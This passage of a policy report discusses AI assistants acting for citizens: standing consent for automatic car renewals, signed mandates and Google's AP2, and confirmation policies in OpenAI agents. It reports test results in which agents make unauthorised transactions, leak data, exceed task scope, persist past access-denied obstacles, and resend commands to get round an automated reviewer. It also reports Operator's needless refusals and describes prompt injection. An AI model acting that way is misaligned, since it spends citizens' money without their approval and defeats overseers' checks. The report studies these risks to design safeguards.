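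Convenience is a weaker argument for AutoGov. Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), a summary of an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, reports that a digital service takes about two minutes. He also told Ghaith, a reporter for the newspaper Aletihad, that TAMM saves 34 million visits to service centres a year. That figure covers the whole app, and people who renew by tapping a button also avoid the visit. Compared with tapping a button, AutoGov saves about two minutes and meets any deadlines that people would otherwise have missed. Meeting those deadlines is probably worth far more than the time saved, but the officials' figures don't count it.

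Asking for approval every time also has a drawback, since people tend to stop reading a prompt that never changes. Owners are more likely to pay attention if the system interrupts them only when something is different.

The main argument against standing consent is that the owner agreed based on facts that may no longer be true. Al Hassan's promise that people can forget about the renewal makes this worse, because someone who has forgotten the arrangement won't think to cancel it when they sell the car. A reminder with a "renew" button would prevent many missed deadlines without this risk, but it would do little for people who ignore reminders, perhaps because they are ill or travelling. These people gain the most from automatic renewal and are also the least likely to notice when it goes wrong.

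### The Direct Debit Guarantee

British banks have long dealt with a similar problem. A Direct Debit is an instruction that lets an organisation collect varying amounts from a person's bank account. All banks that accept these instructions offer the Direct Debit Guarantee, which Direct Debit, the scheme's website, sets out in full:

- The organisation must announce any change to the amount, date or frequency in advance, normally by 10 working days.
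- If the organisation or the bank makes an error, the bank gives the payer a full and immediate refund.
- The payer can cancel at any time by contacting the bank.

The bank handles both the refund and the cancellation, so the payer doesn't have to persuade the organisation that took the money. This would be especially useful where that organisation also runs the assistant.

The Guarantee does not cancel the underlying debt, so a customer who gets a refund may still owe the bill. It also protects payers from other people's mistakes, but not their own inattention. GoCardless' *The Direct Debit Guarantee in Plain English* explains that a payer can reclaim a payment taken without the correct notice, but Lowell's *Direct Debit Guarantee* lists forgetting to cancel among the cases where no refund applies.

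DVLA's Direct Debit scheme for vehicle tax is a close parallel to AutoGov. *Vehicle tax Direct Debit payments*, the official guide, says that the tax renews automatically and that the payer gets an email or letter with the payment dates. If a payment fails, DVLA emails the payer and tries again within four working days. If that also fails, it cancels the Direct Debit and emails the payer to say the vehicle is no longer taxed. These messages go to the account holder, who need not be the car's registered keeper. If a daughter pays the tax on her father's car, she would get the warning, and he could go on driving illegally without knowing it.

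In the table, "not stated" means that the launch statement or, for Dubai, the two press reports don't cover the point.

| | AutoGov | Dubai's automatic renewal | UK vehicle tax by Direct Debit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | General reminders of tasks and deadlines | Message that renewal is under way, and confirmation of the fee | Payment dates by email or letter; normally 10 working days' notice of changes |
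| Spending limit | Not stated | A maximum for fines, and the balance in the wallet | None, but the payer can cancel after getting notice |
| Cancellation | Not stated | Not stated | Through the bank, at any time |
| Mistaken payment | Not stated | Not stated | Full refund from the bank |

### A car renewal in year two

Suppose Huda buys a new car in Abu Dhabi and consents to having its registration renewed every March. The screen shows a fee of 350 dirhams (about $95), the amount Gulf News reported for Dubai. The first renewal goes smoothly. Before the second, one of three things happens.

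#### The fee has doubled

If Huda set a limit of 400 dirhams, her consent doesn't cover a fee of 700. If she set no limit, it's less clear whether it does. She needs a registered car, the government sets the fee, and she would probably rather pay than drive illegally. But she agreed after seeing a much lower figure, and AutoGov has weeks to ask her, whereas the employee in the courier example had no chance to check with the manager. She might prefer to sell the car, or the higher fee might be a mistake, for instance because someone recorded her car as a commercial vehicle.

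The assistant should therefore tell her the old fee, the new fee and the reason for the change, and wait for her approval. The British Guarantee would protect her less, because an organisation that gives proper notice can collect the doubled amount unless the payer cancels. The Irish version, reproduced in Oxfam Ireland's *The Direct Debit Guarantee*, also lets payers reclaim a variable payment within eight weeks if it was more than they could reasonably have expected, which may help people who never read the notice.

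If the fee rises only slightly, such as from 350 to 360 dirhams, a notice is enough, and the assistant can treat silence as agreement.

#### Huda has sold the car

She consented to renewing the registration of a car she owned, so her consent ended when she sold the car, even if she never cancelled it. Her consent shouldn't transfer to her next car, which may have a different fee or a co-owner.

If the register shows the sale, the assistant should stop and tell her that the arrangement is over. DVLA similarly cancels the Direct Debit when an owner reports a sale, and refunds any full months of tax left. But it counts those months from the day it receives the information, so an owner who reports the sale late loses money.

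The case is harder if Huda has sold the car but nobody has updated the register. The car still appears to be hers, so a renewal would look valid in every system involved. AutoGov might also pay the new owner's speeding fines. The notice before each renewal should therefore include the question "Do you still own this car?" and a "no" button that stops the payment and starts the transfer. A cancelled insurance policy should also make the assistant pause, because people often cancel their insurance when they sell.

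#### Huda has moved abroad

Her consent, read literally, still covers the renewal because she owns the car and the fee is the same. Whether she wants the renewal depends on facts that no register records, such as whether the car is in storage, on a ship or in daily use by her brother.

The assistant should ask what she wants to do with the car. If she doesn't reply, she may have given up her local phone number and never seen the question. Stopping could then do more harm than renewing, because an unwanted renewal costs her 350 dirhams, while a lapsed registration could leave her brother driving illegally. If the department promised to refund unwanted renewals for, say, 60 days after she learned of them, renewing would be safer. Without that promise, the assistant would be spending her money on a guess, so it should try another way of reaching her before the deadline.

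The assistant could also look for signs of a move in visa or border records. That would catch more cases, but few people who agree to automatic car registration renewal expect the government to check their travel history. Asking about a move in the annual notice is less intrusive.

### What a standing consent should contain

Huda's consent could fit on one screen:

> Renew the registration of my car, plate 12345, each March until 2029. Pay up to 400 dirhams a year. Do not pay fines or change my insurer. Text and email me the amount and date at least 10 working days before you renew. Do not renew if the fee is over my limit or I no longer own the car. I can cancel at any time. If you renew by mistake, refund me and correct the record.

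The notice period, the right to cancel and the refund come from the Guarantee. The Guarantee has no spending limit, so that term comes from Dubai's service. The payment system should enforce the limit, for instance by checking a signed mandate, so that the model cannot exceed it through a misreading.

Fines need separate approval, even small ones. Dubai's cap limits how much an owner pays, but the service could still pay a 200-dirham fine that the owner wanted to contest. If an unpaid fine blocks the renewal, the assistant should tell the owner early enough to contest or pay it before the deadline.

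The consent also needs an end date. Asking every year would defeat its purpose, but an arrangement nobody has reviewed for ten years is barely consent. Three years would suit a new car, because UAE rules exempt new cars from inspection for about that long. After that, someone has to take the car to a testing centre anyway, and the owner could renew the consent then. Al Hassan's promise of never having to think about car registration again can therefore be true only for fairly new cars, unless somebody else takes the car in.

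A refund may not reopen a challenge that the payment closed, so the operator should promise to reverse the legal effect too, and leave any act it cannot reverse out of standing consent. When someone cancels, the assistant should confirm the cancellation and give the date the registration will now lapse. A British driver who cancels a vehicle tax Direct Debit at the bank must tax the vehicle again, and could easily miss this requirement.

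Finally, the assistant shouldn't rely on a user's habits to expand what they have consented to. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) called AutoGov "a self-learning system" in a summary of the launch event. Learning that Huda likes morning appointments is harmless, but if she has paid her last five fines within a day, that doesn't give AutoGov permission to pay the sixth.

Other tasks need different limits. A fixed maximum works badly for water bills because they vary from month to month, but the assistant should ask the user before paying a bill three times the usual size, which could mean a leak. A health appointment is easy to cancel, but consent to book one shouldn't count as consent for AI to analyse the patient's records. Rashid found it unclear what permission that analysis requires in Abu Dhabi.

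### What other governments can learn

*Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that the system works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Axios makes a similar point. This is plausible for TAMM as a whole. Lootah describes connecting more than 40 government entities as mainly an organisational problem, and Rashid credits Abu Dhabi's progress partly to money and the authority to make agencies take part.

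Standing consent for a single renewal requires much less. The DVLA, which operates in a democracy, does it with its own register and the ordinary banking system. Another government could start the same way and leave the dozen linked procedures for later. But if its records are scattered, its assistant would learn of fewer changes than one in a centralised system, where one office's record of a sale can stop a renewal in another. The assistant would then have to ask more questions, and its consents should expire sooner.

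Public trust is harder to copy. Rashid cites a 2026 Edelman survey in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, against 53% in 28 other countries. Some people may be guarded when asked about such a powerful government. Even if the figure is accurate, it only helps explain why residents might sign up, and isn't evidence that AutoGov rarely makes mistakes. People who trust an operator are also less likely to ask about refunds before they consent. A less trusted government might have to publish its terms to attract any users, which would benefit those users.

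Abu Dhabi's preferred measure of success could also hide errors. *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* (Rasheed, 2026) quotes the department's chairman, Ahmed Al Kuttab, on measuring AI by the time it saves. By that measure, the automatic renewal for the car Huda has sold is a success, because she spent no time on it. Counting the automatic transactions that users reversed or disputed would be more informative.

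In October 2026 Abu Dhabi launched TAMM Global, a private company that will offer the platform to governments worldwide, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026). A government that bought the platform would get the software without the public trust or the power over agencies that Abu Dhabi has. Before switching on anything like AutoGov, the buyer should ask how often users have reversed AutoGov's transactions, and write its own terms for consent, cancellation and refunds.

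## Signed mandates: limits on authority that a computer can check

Huda's consent let the assistant pay up to 400 dirhams a year to renew her car's registration. That limit protects her only if something stops a larger payment. Developers can write the limit into the model's instructions, or the payment system can refuse anything above it. The second approach needs a mandate that ordinary software can read. The mandate records what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. Whoever grants it signs it digitally with a secret key, so the software can detect forgeries and later changes.

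### Why instructions to the model are not enough

Suppose a department tells its assistant never to pay a fine above £80 without asking. The assistant will usually obey, but it may mistake one fine of £160 for two of £80, or lose track of the rule in a long conversation. It may also read a letter with hidden text telling it to ignore the limit, an attack known as prompt injection. A payment system with its own record of the limit compares £160 with £80 and refuses the payment, whatever the assistant has read.

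South and colleagues give the example of a traveller using an agent to book flights. The traveller could give the agent a card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but would depend on the model to comply. They think it safer for the booking site to store the card and enforce a spending limit. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of such controls, add that information can properly influence what an agent does without giving it any authority. An assistant may learn from a council's letter that a penalty has gone up to £160, but the letter doesn't authorise it to pay more than the driver agreed to.

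Plain language is also too vague for some limits, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a person state their limits in ordinary words, a model translate them into precise rules, and the person approve the rules before any software enforces them. They accept that people may miss subtle errors in the translation, and the software would then enforce the wrong rules.

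Precise rules work best for things that software can list or measure, such as records, payees, sums and dates. "Pay the fine unless I have a good case" is a sensible instruction, but no payment system can check whether the case is good.

### Logging in as the citizen or acting for the citizen

The simplest way to let an agent act for a citizen is to give it the citizen's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, calls this impersonation. The service can't distinguish the agent from the citizen. If a driver, Megan, gave an assistant her password to change the address on her licence, the assistant could also order a replacement licence, and the DVLA's log would record both as Megan's actions.

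The alternative is delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that names both the citizen and the agent. The service can then give the agent fewer powers than the citizen has, and its log can record which of them acted.

South and colleagues propose a "delegation token" for this purpose. The table fills in their fields for Megan's change of address, with invented entries.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
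|---|---|---|
| Citizen | A reference to Megan's verified identity | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent | A reference to the assistant's own identity record | Shows which program is acting, and can list its known limitations |
| Goal | "Update my address after a move" | Helps the service direct the agent to the right place |
| Scope | The address on the driving licence; no other records and no payments | Lets the service refuse anything else |
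| Validity | Expires on 30 June; a web address for checking whether Megan has withdrawn it | Stops old or cancelled permissions from working |
| Logging | A web address for reporting what the agent did | Helps people trace mistakes |
| Signature | Made with Megan's key | Reveals forgery or alteration |

Before changing anything, the DVLA's software would check the signature, look up both identities and compare the request with the mandate's scope. It would reject the agent's order for a £14 photograph, even if the model's output indicated that Megan needed one.

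South and colleagues argue that such credentials reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, because the other party can check an agent's permission instead of judging by appearances. If the portal in *Williams* had required a mandate signed by the client for the final order, the firm would have had none to submit.

The scheme reduces Megan's privacy because a sign-in provider that confirms her identity at each service can also see which services her agent visits. When the state provides the sign-in, it could compile a detailed history of her dealings with government, so it should keep only the records it needs to trace errors.

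### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed mandates to purchases. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

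The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. A shopping agent puts the order together. A merchant supplies the goods, and a payment processor handles the merchant's side of the payment. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases them only for an authorised payment. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms. Ordinary software must run this screen, because a language model could misstate the terms.

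Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the money. South describes an earlier version of the protocol, which used the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

| | User present | User absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The user signs the exact order | The user signs a list of acceptable items and merchants; the agent later signs the exact order | The merchant |
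| Payment Mandate | The user signs the exact amount, payee and payment method | The user signs limits, such as a maximum amount, allowed payees and dates; the agent later signs the exact payment | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where relevant, the card network |

The merchant signs the order first. Software then computes the signed order's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes. Both final mandates include this hash, so a thief could not use a stolen approval for a different purchase.

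When the user will be absent, she signs an "open" mandate that sets limits instead of final details. It also names the agent's digital key, so that no other program can use the mandate. Once the agent finds an order within the limits, it signs a "closed" mandate for that order and presents both mandates together. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandate complies with the open one. If a merchant can't tell whether an order complies, it can ask the user to return and approve the order. Each party returns a signed receipt saying whether it accepts or rejects the mandate.

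AP2 lets either the user or the agent's provider sign the mandate. The user signs with a credential they hold, for example in a digital wallet. If the provider signs, it gets the user's approval on its own screen and uses its own key. That may be good enough for a retail purchase, but if a government assistant worked this way, the state would be certifying that the citizen had agreed to pay the state. A signature from the citizen's own wallet is better evidence, because the department can't produce it alone.

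### The European rule on amount and payee

European banks already tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. Under EU rules that took effect in 2019, the customer must see both, and the approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. If a fraudster changes the account number after the customer has approved a transfer, the bank has to reject the code. The rules exempt some payments, including small ones and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee.

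The EU rule has the advantage of being law, whereas companies choose whether to adopt AP2. The rule also has the bank do the check, and the bank answers to a regulator. But it covers less, because the code need not identify what the payment is for. It is also hard to apply when the user is absent, since an open mandate approves a maximum and leaves the actual amount for later.

### A mandate to pay one fine

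Suppose Megan receives a £160 penalty from TfL, which will accept £80 if she pays within 14 days. She is about to go trekking and won't be paid until 10 June. TfL does not take AP2 mandates, but if it did, she could sign one with these terms:

- Pay penalty TL-4471 and nothing else.
- Pay only TfL, from my debit card.
- Pay no more than £80.
- Pay no earlier than 10 June and no later than 14 June.

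The table gives the result of five requests that the assistant might then make.

| Request | What decides it | Result under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| £80 for TL-4471 on 12 June | Every limit matches | The payment goes through, and the agent receives signed receipts |
| £160 for TL-4471 on 13 June, because the discount ended sooner than Megan thought | The maximum amount | The credential provider refuses |
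| £80 for TL-9002, a second penalty, on 12 June | The penalty number in the Checkout Mandate | TfL refuses |
| £80 for TL-4471 again, after the first attempt timed out | A ban on trying again without a rejection receipt | The agent must not try; if it does, the payment companies may refuse but don't have to |
| £80 for TL-4471 on 12 June, after Megan has cancelled the mandate | None of the checks that AP2 lists | The payment may go through |

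When the £160 payment is refused, the assistant should tell Megan at once that the discount has gone, because she may now prefer to challenge the penalty.

The second penalty shows why the mandate needs more than an amount and a payee. Both penalties are for £80 and owed to TfL, so the request passes every limit on the payment itself. A bank applying only the European rule wouldn't notice if faulty software had swapped one penalty number for the other. Under AP2, the credential provider doesn't need to know which penalty Megan is paying, so TfL has to catch the error, but a collecting authority would have little reason to check if it were content to receive money for any outstanding penalty.

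After a timeout, it is unclear whether TfL has received the money. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, so the assistant should check the penalty's status with TfL before paying again. The risk of paying twice is small for a single fine, because TfL's system should show that the case is closed if the first payment went through. The risk is greater for a payment on account, such as one towards a tax bill, because a second £500 looks like an ordinary extra payment.

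The cancelled mandate is the most worrying case. Suppose that on 11 June Megan sees a photograph showing that a tree had hidden the road sign, so she decides to challenge the penalty and cancels the mandate in the assistant's app. The signature is still genuine and every term still matches, just as a signed cheque stays good until the bank knows the customer has stopped it. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows. That helps only if the agent deletes the mandate as asked. If it doesn't, the payment could go through and prevent Megan from challenging the penalty.

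A mistake over units could get past all these checks. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents or pence, so a limit of £80 is written as 8000. But the example below that definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A system that read 8000 as pounds would allow a payment of £8,000, and every signature would still be valid. A department should test its limits with payments just above and just below them before it relies on the protocol.

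### Combined limits, single use and revocation

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. AP2 has a separate budget field for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly, and whoever checks the mandate must keep a running total. Spending can still exceed the budget when two requests arrive together. For example, Megan sets a budget of £200 for bills, and her assistant tries to pay a £150 water bill and a £150 council tax bill at the same moment. Both requests are checked against the full £200, so both payments go through and she spends £300.

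*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves this by reserving the money before authorising the payment. The first request sets aside £150. The second fails because only £50 is left. Blackburn, Hines and their colleagues are all executives of ChainIT, the company that makes the system, so the paper is better evidence of how such a check could work than of how well it works.

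Some combinations of permitted actions are risky even when no money is involved. An agent might have permission to change Megan's address and permission to order a replacement licence. If it does both within an hour, the new licence goes to the new address, which is what an identity thief would want. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, so a department with several servers would have to make them share one history.

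Blackburn and colleagues prevent reuse with a short-lived credential that authorises one exact transaction. The payment system uses up the credential as it makes the payment, so a second attempt fails. This is stronger than AP2's approach, which requires the agent not to submit duplicates but lets payment companies decide whether to refuse them. Since AP2 assumes that the agent may be an attacker, a government adopting it should require the receiving side to refuse duplicates.

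Revocation is harder, and South describes it as largely unsolved for credentials that services can check without contacting the issuer. If Megan's assistant has passed part of its task to a second agent, her cancellation may never reach that agent. South suggests capping the number of times an agent can use a credential, to limit the damage from a late cancellation. The OpenID Foundation is also working on a standard way for services to notify one another when someone withdraws access.

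Blackburn and colleagues propose that the system may rely on a recent copy of the mandate's status for a low-risk payment, but has to request the current status for a high-risk one. The same rule would suit government. A department could issue an income certificate based on a status check from ten minutes ago. It should check whether the mandate is still in force immediately before a payment that closes a case or an application for a final divorce order. If it gets no answer, it should do nothing.

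Several people may authorise the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant of authority remains. This rule suits two parents who have each allowed an assistant to manage their child's school application, if either may act alone. But if closing a company needs the approval of two directors, one director's withdrawal should stop the application. The mandate therefore has to record whether its signatories can act separately or only together.

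### What a mandate cannot show

AP2 is meant to give merchants "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning evidence that the user can't later disown. But a signature proves only that someone with access to Megan's key approved certain terms. The mandate is valid even if she misunderstood what she was giving up and believed that she could pay now and challenge the penalty later.

The error can also come earlier, when the agent drafts the mandate from its conversation with the user, as it does in AP2. If Megan typed "sort out my TfL fine", wanting help to challenge it, and the assistant drafted a payment mandate, she might approve it on a small screen at an airport. The payment would then pass every later check because it matched the mandate. The employee in *Williams* might just as easily have signed a mandate with the wrong name on it.

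Stronger evidence of approval may leave citizens worse off. With an ordinary online form, Megan could argue that the page was confusing or that the assistant misread her. A department could dismiss that argument more easily if it held a signed mandate. An official reviewing her complaint should therefore read the conversation that led to the mandate as well as the mandate.

However, a mandate gives her good evidence if the assistant exceeds it. If it pays TL-9002, she can show that she authorised only TL-4471. South and colleagues also compare their credentials to the agreed error-checking procedures in the American electronic transactions law. If a registry agreed to check mandates but didn't, the citizen might be able to cancel a filing that the check would have stopped.

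The approval screen would cause fewer misunderstandings if it warned, as the notice of a fine does, that paying ends the right to challenge. The department could also turn some of a citizen's conditions into limits that software can check. AP2 lets other organisations define new kinds of limit, and any system that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. TfL could define a limit that blocks payment while a challenge is open. Megan's challenge would then stop the payment even if her cancellation had not arrived.

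AP2 covers only payments, but its documentation suggests the same authorisation method could have wider uses. A mandate for a change of address could name the register, the record and the new address. Each registry would have to agree on the fields and build the checks, which would probably take more work than writing the mandate format.

### Citizens who bring their own agents

A department knows which assistant it runs, but it knows much less about a commercial agent that a citizen sends to its website. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that two Australian officials described this problem at a conference in September 2026. Both expected people's own agents to deal with government agents eventually. Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the tax office, imagined telling his agent in mid-July to fill in his tax return, but thought government services were still "a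 long way" from allowing it.

Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of the benefits agency Services Australia, said it quickly becomes difficult to prove who someone is, because "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity". He expected someone to solve this. He also asked what responsibility government would have if a person set up an agent without adequate limits.

Delegated credentials would provide much of the missing technical infrastructure, but they would leave Thorpe's question about liability open. One reasonable rule would make the department undo any act it could have detected was outside the mandate, since it could have refused. Liability for acts within the mandate is harder to assign. If the agent's maker designed it to draft needlessly broad mandates, the citizen is a poor choice to bear the loss, but the department may have done nothing wrong either.

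Waiting for an answer won't keep agents out. South notes that some agents operate a web browser as a person would, and that services can hardly tell them from people. If a tax office offers no proper route for agents, some taxpayers will give their agents their passwords. The office would then face the same errors but know less about their causes.

### When filing becomes easy

Easier filing may also bring in more requests than an office can handle. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for services where demand had surged and officials or a reputable source attributed the surge to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries, and officials made the connection in 58 of the cases. For example, some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, said AI-written claims were largely responsible for a 55%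 rise in their caseload in 2025.

The study can't establish how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and policy changes and other factors also affect demand. The method may also miss cases, because officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than an AI-completed form. In 87% of the cases, the apparent cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and people seem to have submitted nearly all of it by hand. Agents that can file without help could add to the problem, but they have not been its main source so far.

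Schmitz and colleagues think the risk is highest where a successful request is worth money and complicated paperwork has kept people away. Appeals against fines may fit that description. If Megan's assistant can draft a challenge in ten seconds, she has little reason not to try. Some of the extra challenges will be hopeless, but others will come from people who had a good case and were put off by the form, and a department can't tell from the total how many there are of each.

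The quickest responses make applying harder. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases, but warn that they fall hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with technology. A £20 fee for challenging an £80 penalty would deter a low-income driver with a sound case far more than a wealthy driver with a weak one.

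They recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services before a surge. A department that knows which citizen is behind each request can limit requests per person, however many agents that person uses. For instance, it could accept one open challenge per penalty and automatically reject duplicates. Limiting requests per agent would be a mistake, because thousands of people may use the same assistant and would use up its allowance between them.

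Limits per person don't restrict the length of each submission, and some submissions to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A structured form, with a box for the reason and a place for the photograph of the hidden sign, would control length better and be easier for an honest agent to complete. The limits also have to follow people's legal rights. A driver with five penalties has the right to challenge all five, so software that stopped her at three would deny her that right for the other two.

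## Asking before acting: confirmation in commercial AI agents

Megan's mandate could stop the assistant from paying £160 or settling the wrong penalty, but not from making a payment that met every limit and still wasn't what she wanted. To prevent that, somebody has to ask her. Companies selling AI agents to the public faced this problem early, because their agents were buying goods and sending emails by 2025. Their main answer was to train the agent to stop and wait for approval before taking a consequential step.

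### Which steps Operator had to ask about

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. A department that gives its assistant a single command for changing an address knows what the assistant can do with it, but Operator could click on almost anything, so OpenAI relied more on the model to recognise risky clicks.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company sorted the steps of a task by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. An agent buying shoes could search the shops and go to the checkout without the user's approval, but needed approval to complete the purchase. It also needed approval to send an email or delete a calendar event. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025) reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it to ask "before the final step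 of any task with external side effects" and not to ask before adding an item to a basket.

That works for shopping, since abandoning a basket does no harm. In a government transaction, however, an intermediate step may be binding. Paying an outstanding fine is a step in renewing a car's registration in Abu Dhabi, but by paying it the owner could lose the chance to contest it. A government assistant should therefore ask before every binding step, wherever it falls in the task.

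OpenAI considered some tasks too risky for Operator even with the user's approval. Operator was supposed to refuse bank transactions and share dealing, and in a test of such high-risk tasks it refused 94% of them. On email sites and some others, it paused whenever the user stopped watching. This caution also led to needless refusals. In a test for these, Operator behaved correctly 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. If a shopping agent refuses a harmless request, the user can go to the shop's website, but a citizen who turned to a government assistant because the forms were too hard may give up.

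### How often the agents asked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 troublesome errors, eight of which a user could have corrected within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two batches of email labels removed by mistake, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The reminder could have done the most harm, although it cost no money and might seem safe for an agent to set without asking.

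OpenAI then tested the trained agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, a percentage known as recall. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, a successor that combined Operator with research tools, compared with 90.8% for the first Operator and 92.1% for a version based on the o3 model. OpenAI considered the 91.0% figure an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were faults in the test. Among the most critical actions, recall was 100% for financial transactions and for changing who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

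A model can learn to recognise a payment, but it may be worse at recognising that a date in a reminder matters. Many government transactions, such as a change of address, look more like the reminder than the payment.

Recall also doesn't account for needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% despite being too tedious to use. A department should measure precision too, the share of the assistant's questions that were needed.

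OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them to reach that reduction. This calculation is rough because the 90% and 92% figures probably come from different tests. But the estimate seems to assume very attentive users, and OpenAI does not report how many mistakes users caught in its account of the confirmation tests.

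### Testing agents in confusing workplaces

By September 2026, OpenAI was also measuring what went wrong when agents worked in difficult conditions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous, the permissions are complicated and some records look alike, but every task can be completed safely. The solicitors' employee in *Williams* faced a similar situation when choosing from a list of open cases.

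OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and get approval. The table shows how often the models caused any unintended outcome and how often they made unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Any unintended outcome, without the policy | With the policy | Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
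| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the three older models. With it, Luna made fewer unauthorised transactions than Astra did without it, so a department shouldn't count on a better model to make up for missing rules. Even Astra, which was trained to follow the policy and given a copy, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. OpenAI built these tests to cause mistakes, so everyday rates should be much lower. But a government assistant will still face some confusing cases every day, so the software that submits its transactions should refuse any transaction without a recorded approval.

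The policy did less to protect privacy. It reduced data leaks by the three older models, but Astra's rate was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. Perhaps models treat disclosing an address in an email as part of writing it rather than as a separate action. For a citizen, disclosure can be the least reversible action, because nobody can take back an address once a violent former partner has it.

On a similar test, OpenAI found that Astra caused unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that extra confirmation and automated review improved Astra's results further. In automated review, a second model checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around these blocks in 5% of test runs, mostly by resending nearly the same command, while Astra never did.

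Astra persisted more often when the obstacle was part of the website or program it was using, such as an "access denied" message. It looked for another way to do the job in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. A government assistant that persisted in this way might change an answer on a form after a registry had rejected the application. It would need the citizen's approval again, because the citizen had approved the form with the original answer.

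### Dots, which work while the user is away

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer, handles recurring work and follows up by email and text message. Operator could pause when its user looked away, but a dot must do much of its work with nobody watching. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate confirmation policy for Dots and gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions. In early trials, testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in how they sought approval. Changes to the policy fixed these weaknesses in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

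Two further experiments tested whether the agent, Dots, could keep track of what it was allowed to do. In the first, something changed halfway through a task; for example, the user withdrew permission. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed the permissions. The four failures involved unclear boundaries.

The second test gave a dot a series of related tasks, often with a different scope for each. The user sometimes changed the scope without saying so, and the dot had to infer the change from records and earlier decisions. It went moderately beyond its permission, for example by carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

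A house move is a series of this kind. Megan might tell the assistant about a medical condition so that it can register her with a new doctor, then ask it to update her driving licence. If it passes the condition to the DVLA, it has used information she gave for one purpose to do something else with legal consequences. Giving the assistant only the information each transaction needs would be safer than relying on the model to keep track of ten boundaries. A separate confirmation for each transaction would also let Megan see what the assistant had carried over.

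OpenAI adapted its automated reviewer to Dots as well, and tested it on 30 doctored examples in each of six categories, including spending and unauthorised messages. The reviewer did slightly worse where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Those are good cases to send to the citizen, who knows what they authorised. A reviewer could approve clear, low-risk requests itself, so people would have fewer prompts to read.

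### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

No confirmation policy can list every act that might matter, so an agent's conduct also depends on its general training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is minimising harm, which includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects.

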